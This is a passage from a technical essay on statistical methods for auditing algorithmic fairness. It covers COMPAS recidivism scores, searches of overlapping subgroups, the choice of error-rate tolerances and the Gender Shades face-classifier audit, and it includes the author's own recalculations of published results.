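Selecting fewer people makes it easier to meet all three conditions. Bell and colleagues attribute this to a higher PPV, but a margin in percentage points is also easier to meet when the rates are small. False positive rates of 1% and 6% differ by only five points, yet innocent members of one group would face six times the risk of being wrongly selected. An auditor who accepts approximate equality should therefore check ratios as well as differences.

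Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Bell and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because base rates ten points apart can count as nearly equal when the margin is five points. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that adding intersectional groups leaves fewer solutions, but they do not consider this a reason to exclude those groups.

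### Whether the base rates are real

All of this assumes the recorded base rates are accurate, but ProPublica's data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders of one race, the recorded base rates may differ even if the true rates are the same.

For example, suppose 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended, and police arrested 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be about 52% and 40%, close to those in Broward County. A perfect tool would label exactly the 60% in each group who reoffended. Measured against arrests, however, its false positive rate would be 17% for Black defendants and 34% for white defendants, because uncaught reoffenders would count as errors (own calculations).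 Biased records can therefore show a gap where none exists. Because the records in this scenario make a tool look harsher on white defendants than it is, they could also hide a real gap that disadvantages Black defendants.

The theorems still hold in such a case, because they apply to whichever outcome the auditor records. But if the true base rates are equal, a vendor cannot use the theorems to defend unequal error rates as mathematically unavoidable. More data would not correct the bias, because a larger sample of biased records only gives a more precise estimate of the biased rate.

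How far this applies to COMPAS is uncertain. Researchers often use arrests for violent crime because police have less discretion over them, but *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) shows that the likelihood of arrest varies with the offender's race even for violent crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) argue that fairness constraints can correct for biased arrest data, in some cases without making predictions less accurate. They estimate a gap of 12.4% to 19.0%, depending on the method, in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white people, and treat it as racial bias in the data.

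That last step is open to question, because people who look alike in court records may differ in ways that affect whether they reoffend. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS risk category. They found no significant difference in rearrests at first, but in the low-risk category a difference became detectable after about nine months. They suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may partly explain this. If so, the gap would reflect real disadvantage and not only police behaviour.

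Han and colleagues' result also shows that the length of follow-up can determine whether an audit finds a disparity. In ProPublica's two-year table, 35% of Black defendants with a low-risk label reoffended, compared with 29% of white defendants (own calculations). These figures may be unreliable because *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an error in how ProPublica assembled them.

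### The dispute since 2016

Neither side has conceded. CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* lists a 2024 defence of the tool by Northpointe, which now operates as equivant. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), excerpted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing if they also receive written cautions. One caution is that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.

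Researchers generally accept the mathematics but disagree about which measure should count, if any. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, treats unequal error rates as a diagnostic that may point to discrimination in the wider system, not as a constraint for a model to satisfy. Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed might be wrong even if errors fell equally on every group, and no comparison between groups could reveal that.

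## Searching overlapping groups for the worst-treated one

Auditing COMPAS by sex as well as by race would reveal the gap between men and women, but it could still miss a disparity that affects only particular combinations of sex and race. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) proposed searching a huge collection of overlapping groups for the one a system treats worst. This can reveal disparities that a short list of groups would miss. But even a perfectly fair system has a worst-treated group in any sample, so the auditor also needs to know how bad that group would look by chance.

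### A classifier that is fair by race and by sex

Kearns and colleagues' example is a classifier (a system that sorts people into two classes) that favours only Black men and white women. With 400 people, the favourable decisions look like this:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Total | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

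A classifier can select 50% of each race and each sex while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) uses this pattern to illustrate *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The court did not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

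An auditor cannot demand fairness for every possible set of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to groups defined by simple rules about protected attributes. One such rule, a conjunction, lists the required attributes, such as Black, female and over 50. Another, a linear threshold rule, gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values and includes everyone above a cut-off. For example, it could pick out all towns where the share of Black residents plus half the share of Hispanic residents exceeds 40%.

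For each group, the audit calculates

weighted disparity = group's share of the population × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|

The classifier passes if no group's weighted disparity exceeds a tolerance, γ. In the table, men score 0.5 × 0 = 0, and Black women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. To audit false positive rates instead, the auditor weights each group's disparity in those rates by the share of the population that belongs to the group and does not have the predicted outcome.

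### What the weight does for estimation

The weight shrinks the noise in small groups' estimates. Suppose a fair classifier selects half of 10,000 people. The gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for a group of 1,000 and 16 points for a group of ten. Weighting reduces these to 0.15 and 0.016 points (own calculations). A few unlucky decisions can therefore no longer make a tiny group fail the audit.

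The weight also lets an auditor check many groups without needing many more people. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate, for each of m groups, the share of the population that is in the group and selected. This is the main ingredient of the weighted disparity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, shows that all m estimates will be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample contains

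n = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

people. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 30,000 people for ten groups, 53,000 for 1,024 and 88,000 for a million (own calculations). To estimate every group's own selection rate as precisely, the auditor would need that many people in each group.

Linear threshold rules can define infinitely many groups, but they pick out only a limited number of different subsets of any one sample. With two attributes, they can pick out about a million different subsets of 1,000 people, out of 2^1,000 possible subsets (own calculation). The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of people that its rules can divide in every possible way. For linear threshold rules on d attributes, the VC dimension is d + 1. Kearns and colleagues show that the sample needed to audit a classifier grows roughly in proportion to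 the VC dimension, so auditing 18 attributes takes several times as many people as auditing two.

### The search as a prediction problem

The worst-treated group can be hard to find even with enough data. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is as hard as agnostic learning, which means finding the rule in a given class that best predicts a label, even if no rule in the class predicts it well. Here the label is the classifier's decision, and the rule may use only protected attributes.

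Suppose half of all decisions are favourable. Take a group with population share α and selection rate r, and predict a favourable decision for everyone in it and an unfavourable one for everyone else. The prediction is correct for a share αr of the population inside the group. Outside it, a share 1 − α of the population remains, of whom ½ − αr are selected, so the prediction is correct for 1 − α − (½ − αr). The total is

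accuracy = ½ + 2α(r − ½)

For a favoured group, that accuracy is one half plus twice the weighted disparity. In the example, predicting that only Black men are selected is correct for everyone except the white women, or 75% of people, which matches 0.5 + 2 × 0.125. For a disfavoured group, the opposite prediction is equally accurate. The group with the largest weighted disparity therefore gives the best predictor, and an efficient method for finding one can also find the other.

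Computer scientists have strong evidence that no efficient method can solve agnostic learning for every dataset, even when the rules are only conjunctions or linear thresholds. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This hardly matters for many audits, because a computer can check every group. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a rule can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3^10, or 59,049, groups. But with 40 attributes there are about 12 quintillion (own calculations).

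Hsu and colleagues asked whether the problem gets easier when the attributes follow independent normal curves. For linear threshold rules that select exactly half the population, they give an efficient algorithm that comes within any fixed margin of the worst disparity, although its running time rises steeply as the margin shrinks. An auditor can also test whether the data are regular enough for such a guarantee to hold. But for linear threshold groups of any size, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, or even reliably tell whether an unfairly treated group exists. The proof assumes that "learning with errors", a problem used in cryptography, is as hard as experts believe.

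Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, prove under a similar assumption that even for half-population groups, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a margin much below 1/√(log d), where d is the number of attributes. These results describe what happens as d grows, so we can conclude little from them about an audit with five attributes. The guarantee for half-population groups also has limited practical use, since race and sex do not follow normal curves and the people most at risk of being overlooked rarely make up half the population.

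### What the experiments found

In practice, Kearns and colleagues use linear regression to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes, and treat the people with the highest or lowest predictions as the suspect group. This shortcut can miss the worst-treated group, so the disparity it finds is a lower limit on the largest disparity. They also use this method to train fairer classifiers. In each round, an auditing program searches for the worst-treated group, and a learning program builds a new classifier with a penalty for unfairness to the groups found so far. The final system uses a classifier picked at random from all rounds.

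They first tried this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The 18 protected attributes included the racial make-up of each community and of its police force. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, a follow-up by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), reports that the weighted disparity in false positive rates fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to 16%. For a group whose lower-crime communities made up 10% of the data, this would mean a gap falling from 26 percentage points to less than five.

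The follow-up also tested whether fairness on single attributes is enough, using these records and data on law students, school pupils and adults' incomes. In three of the four datasets, classifiers trained to equalise false positive rates for each attribute separately were much less fair across the wider collection of groups than classifiers trained with the full search. For the law students, equalising rates for each attribute separately worked almost as well. This kind of gerrymandering can therefore arise unintentionally, but it does not always.

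To check the shortcut, Kearns and colleagues examined 400 groups of communities directly, using only the percentages of white and Black residents. At first, 61% of these groups had a weighted disparity above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, none exceeded 0.0028. This is reassuring for two attributes, but there are many more groups that a search over 18 attributes could miss.

These experiments do not show how much of the disparity was due to chance, because the researchers trained and audited the classifiers on the same records and treated those records as the whole population. If a classifier wrongly flagged a random 10% of the lower-crime communities, the worst group that linear rules could define from 18 attributes would typically have a weighted disparity of at least 0.01 (own estimate, assuming normally distributed attributes). The original 0.026 is well above that, but the later improvement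 from 0.01 to 0.005 could be partly due to fitting the classifier to noise.

### Comparing the worst group with the worst that chance produces

Scan methods account for chance by repeating the whole search on data in which fairness holds. The first, Bias Scan (Zhang and Neill, 2016), looks for the group whose predicted risks differ most from its actual outcomes. An auditor can simulate fair data by assuming that every predicted risk is correct, so a person with a predicted risk of 30% has a 30% chance of the outcome in each simulated dataset.

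Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, developed Conditional Bias Scan, which compares members of a protected class with similar people outside it. It can therefore detect that a system treats Black women worse than other women, even if its predictions for Black women are no less accurate than those for the population as a whole. It has four steps:

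1. The auditor chooses a protected class and a fairness measure. To examine false positive rates, for example, the auditor keeps only the people who did not have the predicted outcome.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely each member of the class would be to receive the adverse label if membership made no difference. It learns this from people outside the class, giving more weight to those who resemble members.
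3. The program searches for the subgroup whose labels differ most from these expectations.
4. A permutation test compares that subgroup's score with the highest scores found in shuffled data.

Suppose the protected class is women, and one subgroup contains 100 women under 25 who did not reoffend. Based on comparable men, the model expects each to have a 20% chance of a higher-risk label, but 33 of them have it. The score measures how much better the data fit if the odds of the label are q times as high as expected:

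score = 33 ln q − 100 ln(1 + 0.2(q − 1))

It peaks at about 4.6, when q is 1.97 (own calculations).

If the auditor had chosen this subgroup in advance, the result would be strong evidence, since a fair classifier would wrongly label 33 or more of the 100 women only about once in 650 tries. But if the auditor searched 100 separate subgroups of this size, even a fair classifier would produce at least one result this bad about 14% of the time. With 2,592 subgroups, the number of intersectional groups in the European case, the chance rises to about 98% (own calculations).

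The permutation test accounts for this search. If the top score in the real data is 4.6, and 143 of 999 shuffled datasets have a top score at least that high, the p-value is (143 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.144, which is too high to count the subgroup as a finding. Because the shuffled data contain the same overlapping groups, the auditor does not have to work out how the tests depend on one another.

Conditional Bias Scan can combine several values of an attribute, such as three nationalities out of twelve. The six attributes of the European case then allow about 395 million groups, for which Bonferroni's cut-off would be about one in eight billion (own calculations). That is far too strict because most of these groups overlap heavily. To search them quickly, the program starts with a random group and changes one attribute at a time to raise the score. For an attribute with twelve values, it can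 find the best combination by evaluating only 12 of the 4,096 possible subsets. When changing any single attribute no longer helps, it starts again from another group. It will usually find a very high score but may miss the highest.

Boxer and colleagues tested Conditional Bias Scan on 100 partly artificial datasets built from the COMPAS records. In each, they chose a protected class at random and picked a subgroup using two other attributes, including each attribute value with 50% probability. They then altered the data for that subgroup and measured how well different methods detected the bias. Conditional Bias Scan was substantially more accurate than another auditing tool and GerryFair, the software based on Kearns and colleagues' method. But the comparison favours it somewhat, because the altered subgroups were exactly the kind it searches for, whereas GerryFair looks for groups defined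 by linear rules.

Kearns and colleagues object that attempting to examine all possible subgroups, as Bias Scan does, creates a severe multiple-testing problem. Repeating the search on fair data controls false findings but, like the Bonferroni correction, reduces power. An auditor with little data may therefore detect more by searching fewer groups.

A significant scan result is evidence that some group is treated unfairly, but the group's exact boundaries and the size of its gap are less certain. Because the gap was singled out for its size, the estimate will usually be too large and needs retesting on new data. The test also covers only the top-scoring group, so an auditor who wants to report several groups needs a different statistical guarantee.

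### Groups too small to count

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that weighting by population share sets a lower standard of fairness for small groups. If one group is ten times smaller than another, its gap can be ten times as large before the audit objects. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limits are as follows (own calculations):

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|
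| 50% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% or less | any gap |

A classifier could still pass if it was wrong about every member of a 1% group and right about everyone else. In a population of a million, that group would have 10,000 members. If the 2,592 groups in the European case were equally large, each would make up about 0.04% of the population, so none could fail unless the tolerance was below 0.0004 (own calculation). Historically disadvantaged groups are often small, and often make up a smaller share of the data than of the population, so weighting by group size can leave the people who most need protection without it.

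Himmelreich and colleagues also warn that weighting disparities by group size can discourage data collection. In their example, a model is 15% accurate for one group and 85% accurate overall, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted disparity is 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more data on the group and raises its share to 20%, the weighted disparity becomes 0.14 (misprinted as 0.014 in their paper), and the same model fails. Overall accuracy would fall as the group's share grew, but the weighted disparity would still be about 0.11 (own calculation).

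They tested this by retraining models with increasing amounts of data about a small group. The weighted disparity rose for every small group they examined in two datasets, one about incomes and one about bank customers. In two other datasets, it rose at least initially for nearly all the small groups. When they instead enlarged the whole dataset and kept each group's share constant, the weighted disparity stayed about the same or fell.

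Kearns and colleagues weight each group by its share of the population, not its share of the data. An auditor who collects extra data on a small group can therefore still use the group's population share, if it is known, for example from a census. The extra data then make the estimate more precise without making the test stricter, which removes the incentive to avoid collecting them.

Defenders of the weight can also argue that it is unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues call it a "concession" to the difficulty of estimating disparities in small groups, and no audit could guarantee equal protection to a group of five people. Multiplying the weighted disparity by the population size also gives the number of group members whose decisions would change if the group had the average selection rate, which could help a regulator decide where to act first.

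But sampling noise does not justify allowing such large gaps in small groups. The standard error for a group one hundredth the size of another is ten times as large, while the weighting allows a gap 100 times as large. Lowering the tolerance to 0.002 would catch gaps above 20 points in a 1% group, but it would also cause false alarms in large groups. In a sample of 10,000 people, a fair classifier that selects half of them would exceed this tolerance about 42% of the time for a group that makes up half the population (own calculations).

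The weight uses one number for two separate questions, how large a gap is acceptable and how sure the auditor can be that it exists. An auditor can separate them by applying the same tolerance to every group's unweighted gap and using the gap's standard error to account for noise. Some groups will then be too small for any verdict. Himmelreich and colleagues' own proposals set one minimum standard of performance for all groups, but in such cases they depend on who bears the burden of proof.

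## Flagging and certifying many groups with a known error rate

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès show how to test many overlapping groups against one tolerance while limiting the errors in the audit as a whole. Two papers from 2026 replace most of the resampling in this approach with a different statistical method, but their re-audits of COMPAS understate the uncertainty.

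### Disparity, target and tolerance

For each group, the auditor calculates

disparity = average of L in the group − target

where L measures how the system treated one person. To audit wrongful rejections, for example, the auditor looks only at qualified applicants and sets L to 1 for those the tool rejected and 0 for the rest. The target can be a fixed standard, such as 20%, or the average for everyone in the audit. The auditor needs the system's outputs for people whose data the developers did not use in training, but no access to the system itself.

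To flag a group, the auditor starts by assuming that its disparity is within the tolerance and needs strong evidence to reject that assumption. To certify a group, the auditor starts from the opposite assumption, that the disparity exceeds the tolerance, and again needs strong evidence to reject it.

Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the family-wise error rate for certificates but only the false discovery rate for flags. This makes sense for a regulator who investigates each flag before acting, but less sense if a flag leads directly to a penalty. Tang and colleagues warn that falsely declaring a violation can have substantial regulatory costs.

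### A bound for every group at once

To certify groups, the auditor needs margins of error that are all wide enough at the same time in, say, 95% of audits. Cherian and Candès find them with the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every group's disparity and subtract the original estimate. The difference imitates sampling error.
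3. Divide each difference by the error typical of a group that size, and record only the largest result.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the recorded results do not exceed.

Each group's margin is this value multiplied by the typical error for a group of that size. If the largest error stays below the limit, so do all the others. The auditor can certify every group whose measured disparity plus margin is below the tolerance.

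When groups share members, they also share sampling error, which the Bonferroni correction ignores, so its margins are wider than necessary. The bootstrap accounts for the overlap because each bootstrap sample includes all the groups, and the largest error is taken across them. Suppose an auditor examines a group and a subgroup that contains 90% of its members. Bonferroni uses a margin of 1.96 standard errors for each, but 1.76 is enough. If the two groups had no members in common, the required margin would be 1.95, so the bootstrap would barely improve on Bonferroni (own calculations, for one-sided 95% bounds).

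The guarantee still covers very small groups, but their bounds are rarely tight enough to be useful. Cherian and Candès treat groups below 1% of the data differently in their experiments, because the bootstrap is unreliable for them. Below that size, halving a group makes its margin four times as wide, although its sampling error grows only by a factor of 1.4 (own calculation).

The guarantee also holds only for large samples. In one set of simulations with a 10% error limit, at least one bound was wrong in 16% of audits with 100 records and 12% with 1,600. The share of qualifying groups that the auditor could certify rose from 15% to 74% with the larger sample. Computing time is not much of an obstacle, since certifying 1,275 overlapping groups took less than seven seconds on a laptop.

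### Flagging groups

For flagging, the auditor uses the bootstrap to estimate the standard error of each group's disparity, then calculates

z = (measured disparity − tolerance) / standard error

The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then decides which groups to flag.

Cherian and Candès prove that this procedure limits the false discovery rate when the groups are separate, and also when they overlap if L is always 0 or 1. With overlapping groups, a person with L = 1 is above the average of every group they belong to, and a person with L = 0 is below it. Each shared member therefore pushes the groups' results in the same direction, which creates the positive dependence the procedure needs. If L were an error in dollars, someone could be above one group's average and below another's, pushing the two results in opposite directions.

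The proof also requires the target to be known in advance. If the target is the average of the audit data, groups' results can move in opposite directions. If men are above the average, women must be below it. Cherian and Candès expect the limit to hold anyway, based on experiments. They trained models to predict Californians' incomes and audited 89 groups defined by age, race and sex, with 100 to 3,200 people per audit and a limit of 10%. With a fixed target, 1.4% to 4.5% of flags were false on average. In two tests that the proof does not cover, the figure was at most 0.5%. These tests were fairly easy, however, because few groups had a disparity exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

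Overlap also affects what the false discovery rate means. Suppose an audit covers 20 groups and only one has a very small p-value. The next group needs a p-value of 0.005 or less to be flagged. If the auditor adds nine slightly different versions of the first group, all with very small p-values, the cut-off for the next group rises to 0.019 (own calculations). The limit on the false discovery rate still holds, but the auditor has counted one real finding ten times, so any false flags make up a smaller share of the total.

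### From a tolerance of zero to five points

Here is an invented audit of a hiring tool with a target of 20% for wrongful rejections. The auditor uses Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% for flags and Bonferroni at 5% for certificates, and is concerned only with rates above the target (own calculations):

| Group | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | p-value, tolerance of zero | p-value, tolerance of five points | Verdict at five points |
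|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 21% | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | certified |
| B | 10,000 | 22.5% | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | certified |
| C | 5,000 | 20% | 0.50 | above 0.999 | certified |
| D | 2,500 | 26% | below 0.001 | 0.13 | neither |
| E | 900 | 30% | below 0.001 | 0.0005 | flagged |
| F | 100 | 28% | 0.037 | 0.25 | neither |

With a tolerance of zero, the auditor checks whether the tool wrongly rejects more than 20% of a group, and flags every group except C. With a tolerance of five points, the threshold rises to 25%, and the auditor flags only E. With a tolerance of two points, the auditor would flag D and E.

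Raising the tolerance removes the trivial findings for A and B, but it also removes the findings for D and F, which may not be trivial. The 95% interval for F's disparity runs from about −1 to 17 points, so an auditor should collect more data on F rather than treat the missing flag as evidence that the disparity is small.

### COMPAS again

Cherian and Candès used ProPublica's records on 6,781 defendants to look for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average. They audited 48 groups defined by race, sex and age, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants the high false positive rates were concentrated in the young.

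They also looked for groups whose positive predictive value (PPV) was more than five points below average, and flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Because each group contains the next, the three flags may reflect a single problem. The target in both audits was an average estimated from the data, so the proof does not strictly cover either audit.

On certification, they concluded with 90% confidence that the PPV was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. This supports Northpointe's claim that the higher-risk label was no less accurate for Black defendants. They then calculated simultaneous intervals for 58 groups and interpreted them as validating equal PPVs for several Black subgroups. That interpretation is too generous if it rests only on the intervals including zero, since a wide interval also includes large disparities.

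### Replacing the bootstrap

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a method that needs no resampling. To test a possible value of the disparity, the auditor reweights the people in the data so that the weighted disparity equals that value, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. The more the weights have to change, the stronger the evidence against that value.

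In group E, the tool wrongly rejected 270 of 900 people. To bring the rate to 25%, the auditor must reduce each rejected person's weight by a sixth and increase everyone else's by a fourteenth. The test statistic is −2 times the sum of ln(900 × weight) over all 900 people, or 11.5. If the true disparity were exactly five points, the statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.0003 (own calculations).

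In simulations with ten groups and 2,000 records, all the disparities fell within the 95% confidence region in 94% of audits, compared with 93% for the bootstrap. A simplified version was much faster but reached only 91%. For two groups, the bootstrap reached only about 90% even with 8,000 records, which is hard to reconcile with Cherian and Candès's proof. This may be because the researchers combined an upper and a lower bound that each allowed 5% error. The gain in speed matters little for a single audit. The slowest bootstrap run took 50 minutes, but if that covers all 2,000 simulated audits, each took about 1.5 seconds (own calculation).

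The flagging simulations covered only two groups. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% limit on the false flagging rate (also called the false discovery rate), the observed rate never exceeded 1.6%. The method detected a true disparity of 0.075 about 15% of the time and one of 0.15 about 96% of the time. The published detection rates (power) are half as large, apparently because they count both groups even when only one exceeds the tolerance (own calculations).

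A more serious problem is that Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair if the test fails to reject a disparity of zero. If an auditor examined group F alone, the group's interval would include zero and the tool would pass, although the disparity could be 17 points. A vendor could make a certificate more likely by supplying less data. Under Cherian and Candès's definition, by contrast, a group with little data is harder to certify.

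### Certifying violations or screening for them

The October 2026 paper by Tang and colleagues builds the tolerance into the empirical likelihood test. It offers a constrained test for formal findings that a group exceeds the tolerance, and two screening tests for early warnings, where missing a violation may be worse than a false alarm. The proof that the constrained test limits false flags is narrower than Cherian and Candès's because it covers only groups that share no members.

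The researchers simulated audits of 26 separate groups with about 38 people each. The tolerance was 0.25 standard deviations, and they applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%:

| Simulated situation | Constrained test | Screening test | Stronger screening test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flagging rate, no disparity in any group | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| False flagging rate, every group exactly at the tolerance | 5% | 27% | 90% |
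| Power, every group 0.25 above the tolerance | 29% | 32% | 59% |
| Power, every group 0.5 above the tolerance | 91% | 89% | 95% |

In the first two rows, every flag is false, so the rate is the share of audits with at least one flag. The stronger screening test finds many more moderate violations, but it would raise at least one false flag in 90% of audits where every group is exactly at the tolerance. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the screening tests do not control false flags.

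The constrained test seems to offer a better way to get the same sensitivity. Part of each screening test compares two random halves of the same group, which gives no information about the group's disparity and can only add false alarms. According to the paper's formulas, the stronger screening test wrongly flags a single group exactly at the tolerance 12.6% of the time in large samples. At a significance level of 12.6%, the constrained test would detect a violation two standard errors above the tolerance 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the screening test, and would raise fewer false alarms for groups well within the tolerance (own calculations).

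Whether the re-audit of COMPAS finds a violation depends on the tolerance. Tang and colleagues estimate with 90% confidence that the PPV is at least 2.51 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. They find a violation if the tolerance is one point but not if it is three. They call 2.51 a stronger certificate than Cherian and Candès's 1.87, although the two audits used different samples.

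But the PPV for white defendants is also an estimate, based on 854 people. ProPublica's counts reproduce the 2.51 if that estimate is treated as exact. Allowing for its error lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%, so the violation of the one-point tolerance no longer holds at 95% (own calculations). The method requires the error in the target to be negligible, which is unlikely when the target comes from the smaller of the two groups. The January paper's interval for the same gap, 1.8 to 5.8 points at 95% confidence, has the same flaw. Including the extra error would widen it to between about zero and 7.7 points (own calculation).

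### Who should set the tolerance

Ferrara and colleagues consider hand-picked thresholds arbitrary and test each group against zero, so that only the significance level and the amount of data determine the verdict. But zero is also a tolerance, and using it would lead an auditor to flag groups A and B.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes scoring only the part of a gap that noise cannot explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. Group A would score about 0.6 points, E about 7 and F zero (own calculations). Trivial gaps get low scores without the need to set a tolerance, and developers can use a related measure when training a model to avoid correcting gaps that noise could explain. As an audit standard, however, the score would reward collecting less data, because less data widens the interval and lowers the score.

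A legislature or regulator, not the vendor, should therefore decide how large a disparity is acceptable. The vendor benefits from a wide tolerance, and a public body is better placed to weigh the harm of a wrongful rejection against the cost of preventing it. It should decide before the audit, since anyone who had seen the COMPAS results could choose the verdict by setting the tolerance at one point or three.

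Auditors can advise on how much data a tolerance requires. If a tool wrongly rejects 20% of a group and the target is also 20%, an auditor needs about 400 people for an 80% chance of certifying that this one group's rate is within five points of the target. A tolerance of one point requires about 9,900 (own calculations, at the 5% level). A regulator who sets a strict tolerance without requiring more data will get no verdict for most groups.

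The choice of tolerance matters less if the auditor publishes simultaneous bounds for every group. A regulator, a vendor and the people affected can then each apply their own tolerance, even after seeing the results, and the chance of any false certificate is at most 5% in large samples. The Benjamini-Hochberg flags do not allow this, because the auditor calculated their p-values for one tolerance.

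## Gender Shades and groups too small to test

Publishing bounds for every group helps little when a group is so small that its bounds allow almost any result. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known audits of an AI system, avoided this problem because it found a very large gap. It tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. One product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, a gap that would remain statistically significant after correcting for thousands of comparisons. But an auditor looking for a more ordinary gap in a small intersectional group usually has too little data to detect it, even without a correction.

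### Three classifiers and four groups

Earlier collections of test photos included few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 people, had about 22. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These are the shares of each group that the software misclassified:

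| Classifier | Darker women (about 271) | Darker men (about 318) | Lighter women (about 296) | Lighter men (about 385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define these error rates as 1 − PPV, but they seem to have swapped the labels for the PPV and the true positive rate. If IBM's classifier correctly classified 65.3% of the darker women and 88% of the darker men, about 82.3% of the darker people it labelled as women were women (own calculation). That percentage is the PPV, but their table lists it as the true positive rate.

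IBM's system has the widest gap, misclassifying about 94 of 271 darker women and one of 385 lighter men. The formula used for the pymetrics positions gives this gap a z of about 12, which is above the Bonferroni cut-off of about 4.3 for the 2,592 groups in the European case. A gap this wide would usually have passed that cut-off with just over 50 people in each group (own calculations).

A high z-score rules out chance but not other explanations, such as photo quality. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in lighting and pose. IBM's classifier misclassified 33.1% of the darker women and 1.6% of the lighter men. These groups had only about 154 and 64 people, but z is still about 5 (own calculation).

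The error rate for darker women is also higher than the separate effects of sex and skin type would give when added together. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) defines an intersectional effect as the part beyond the sum of the separate effects. IBM's error rate is 0.3% for lighter men, 6.8 points higher for lighter women, and 11.7 points higher for darker men. Adding these gives 18.8% for darker women, but the actual rate is 15.9 points higher. The excess is 13.1 points for Microsoft and 28.6 for Face++ (own calculations).

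Measured as a difference in error rates, the gap between women and men in IBM's classifier was larger among darker people. Measured as a ratio, it was smaller: the classifier failed about three times as often for darker women as for darker men, but about 24 times as often for lighter women as for lighter men. The 24 is very uncertain, however, because the classifier got only one lighter man wrong.

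### What later tests found

By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. IBM's widest gap between groups was still 16.7 points. Microsoft's was 1.5 points, or about four errors among darker women and none among lighter men. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six pairs among four groups (own calculation). Amazon's software, which the original audit did not cover, misclassified 31% of darker women.

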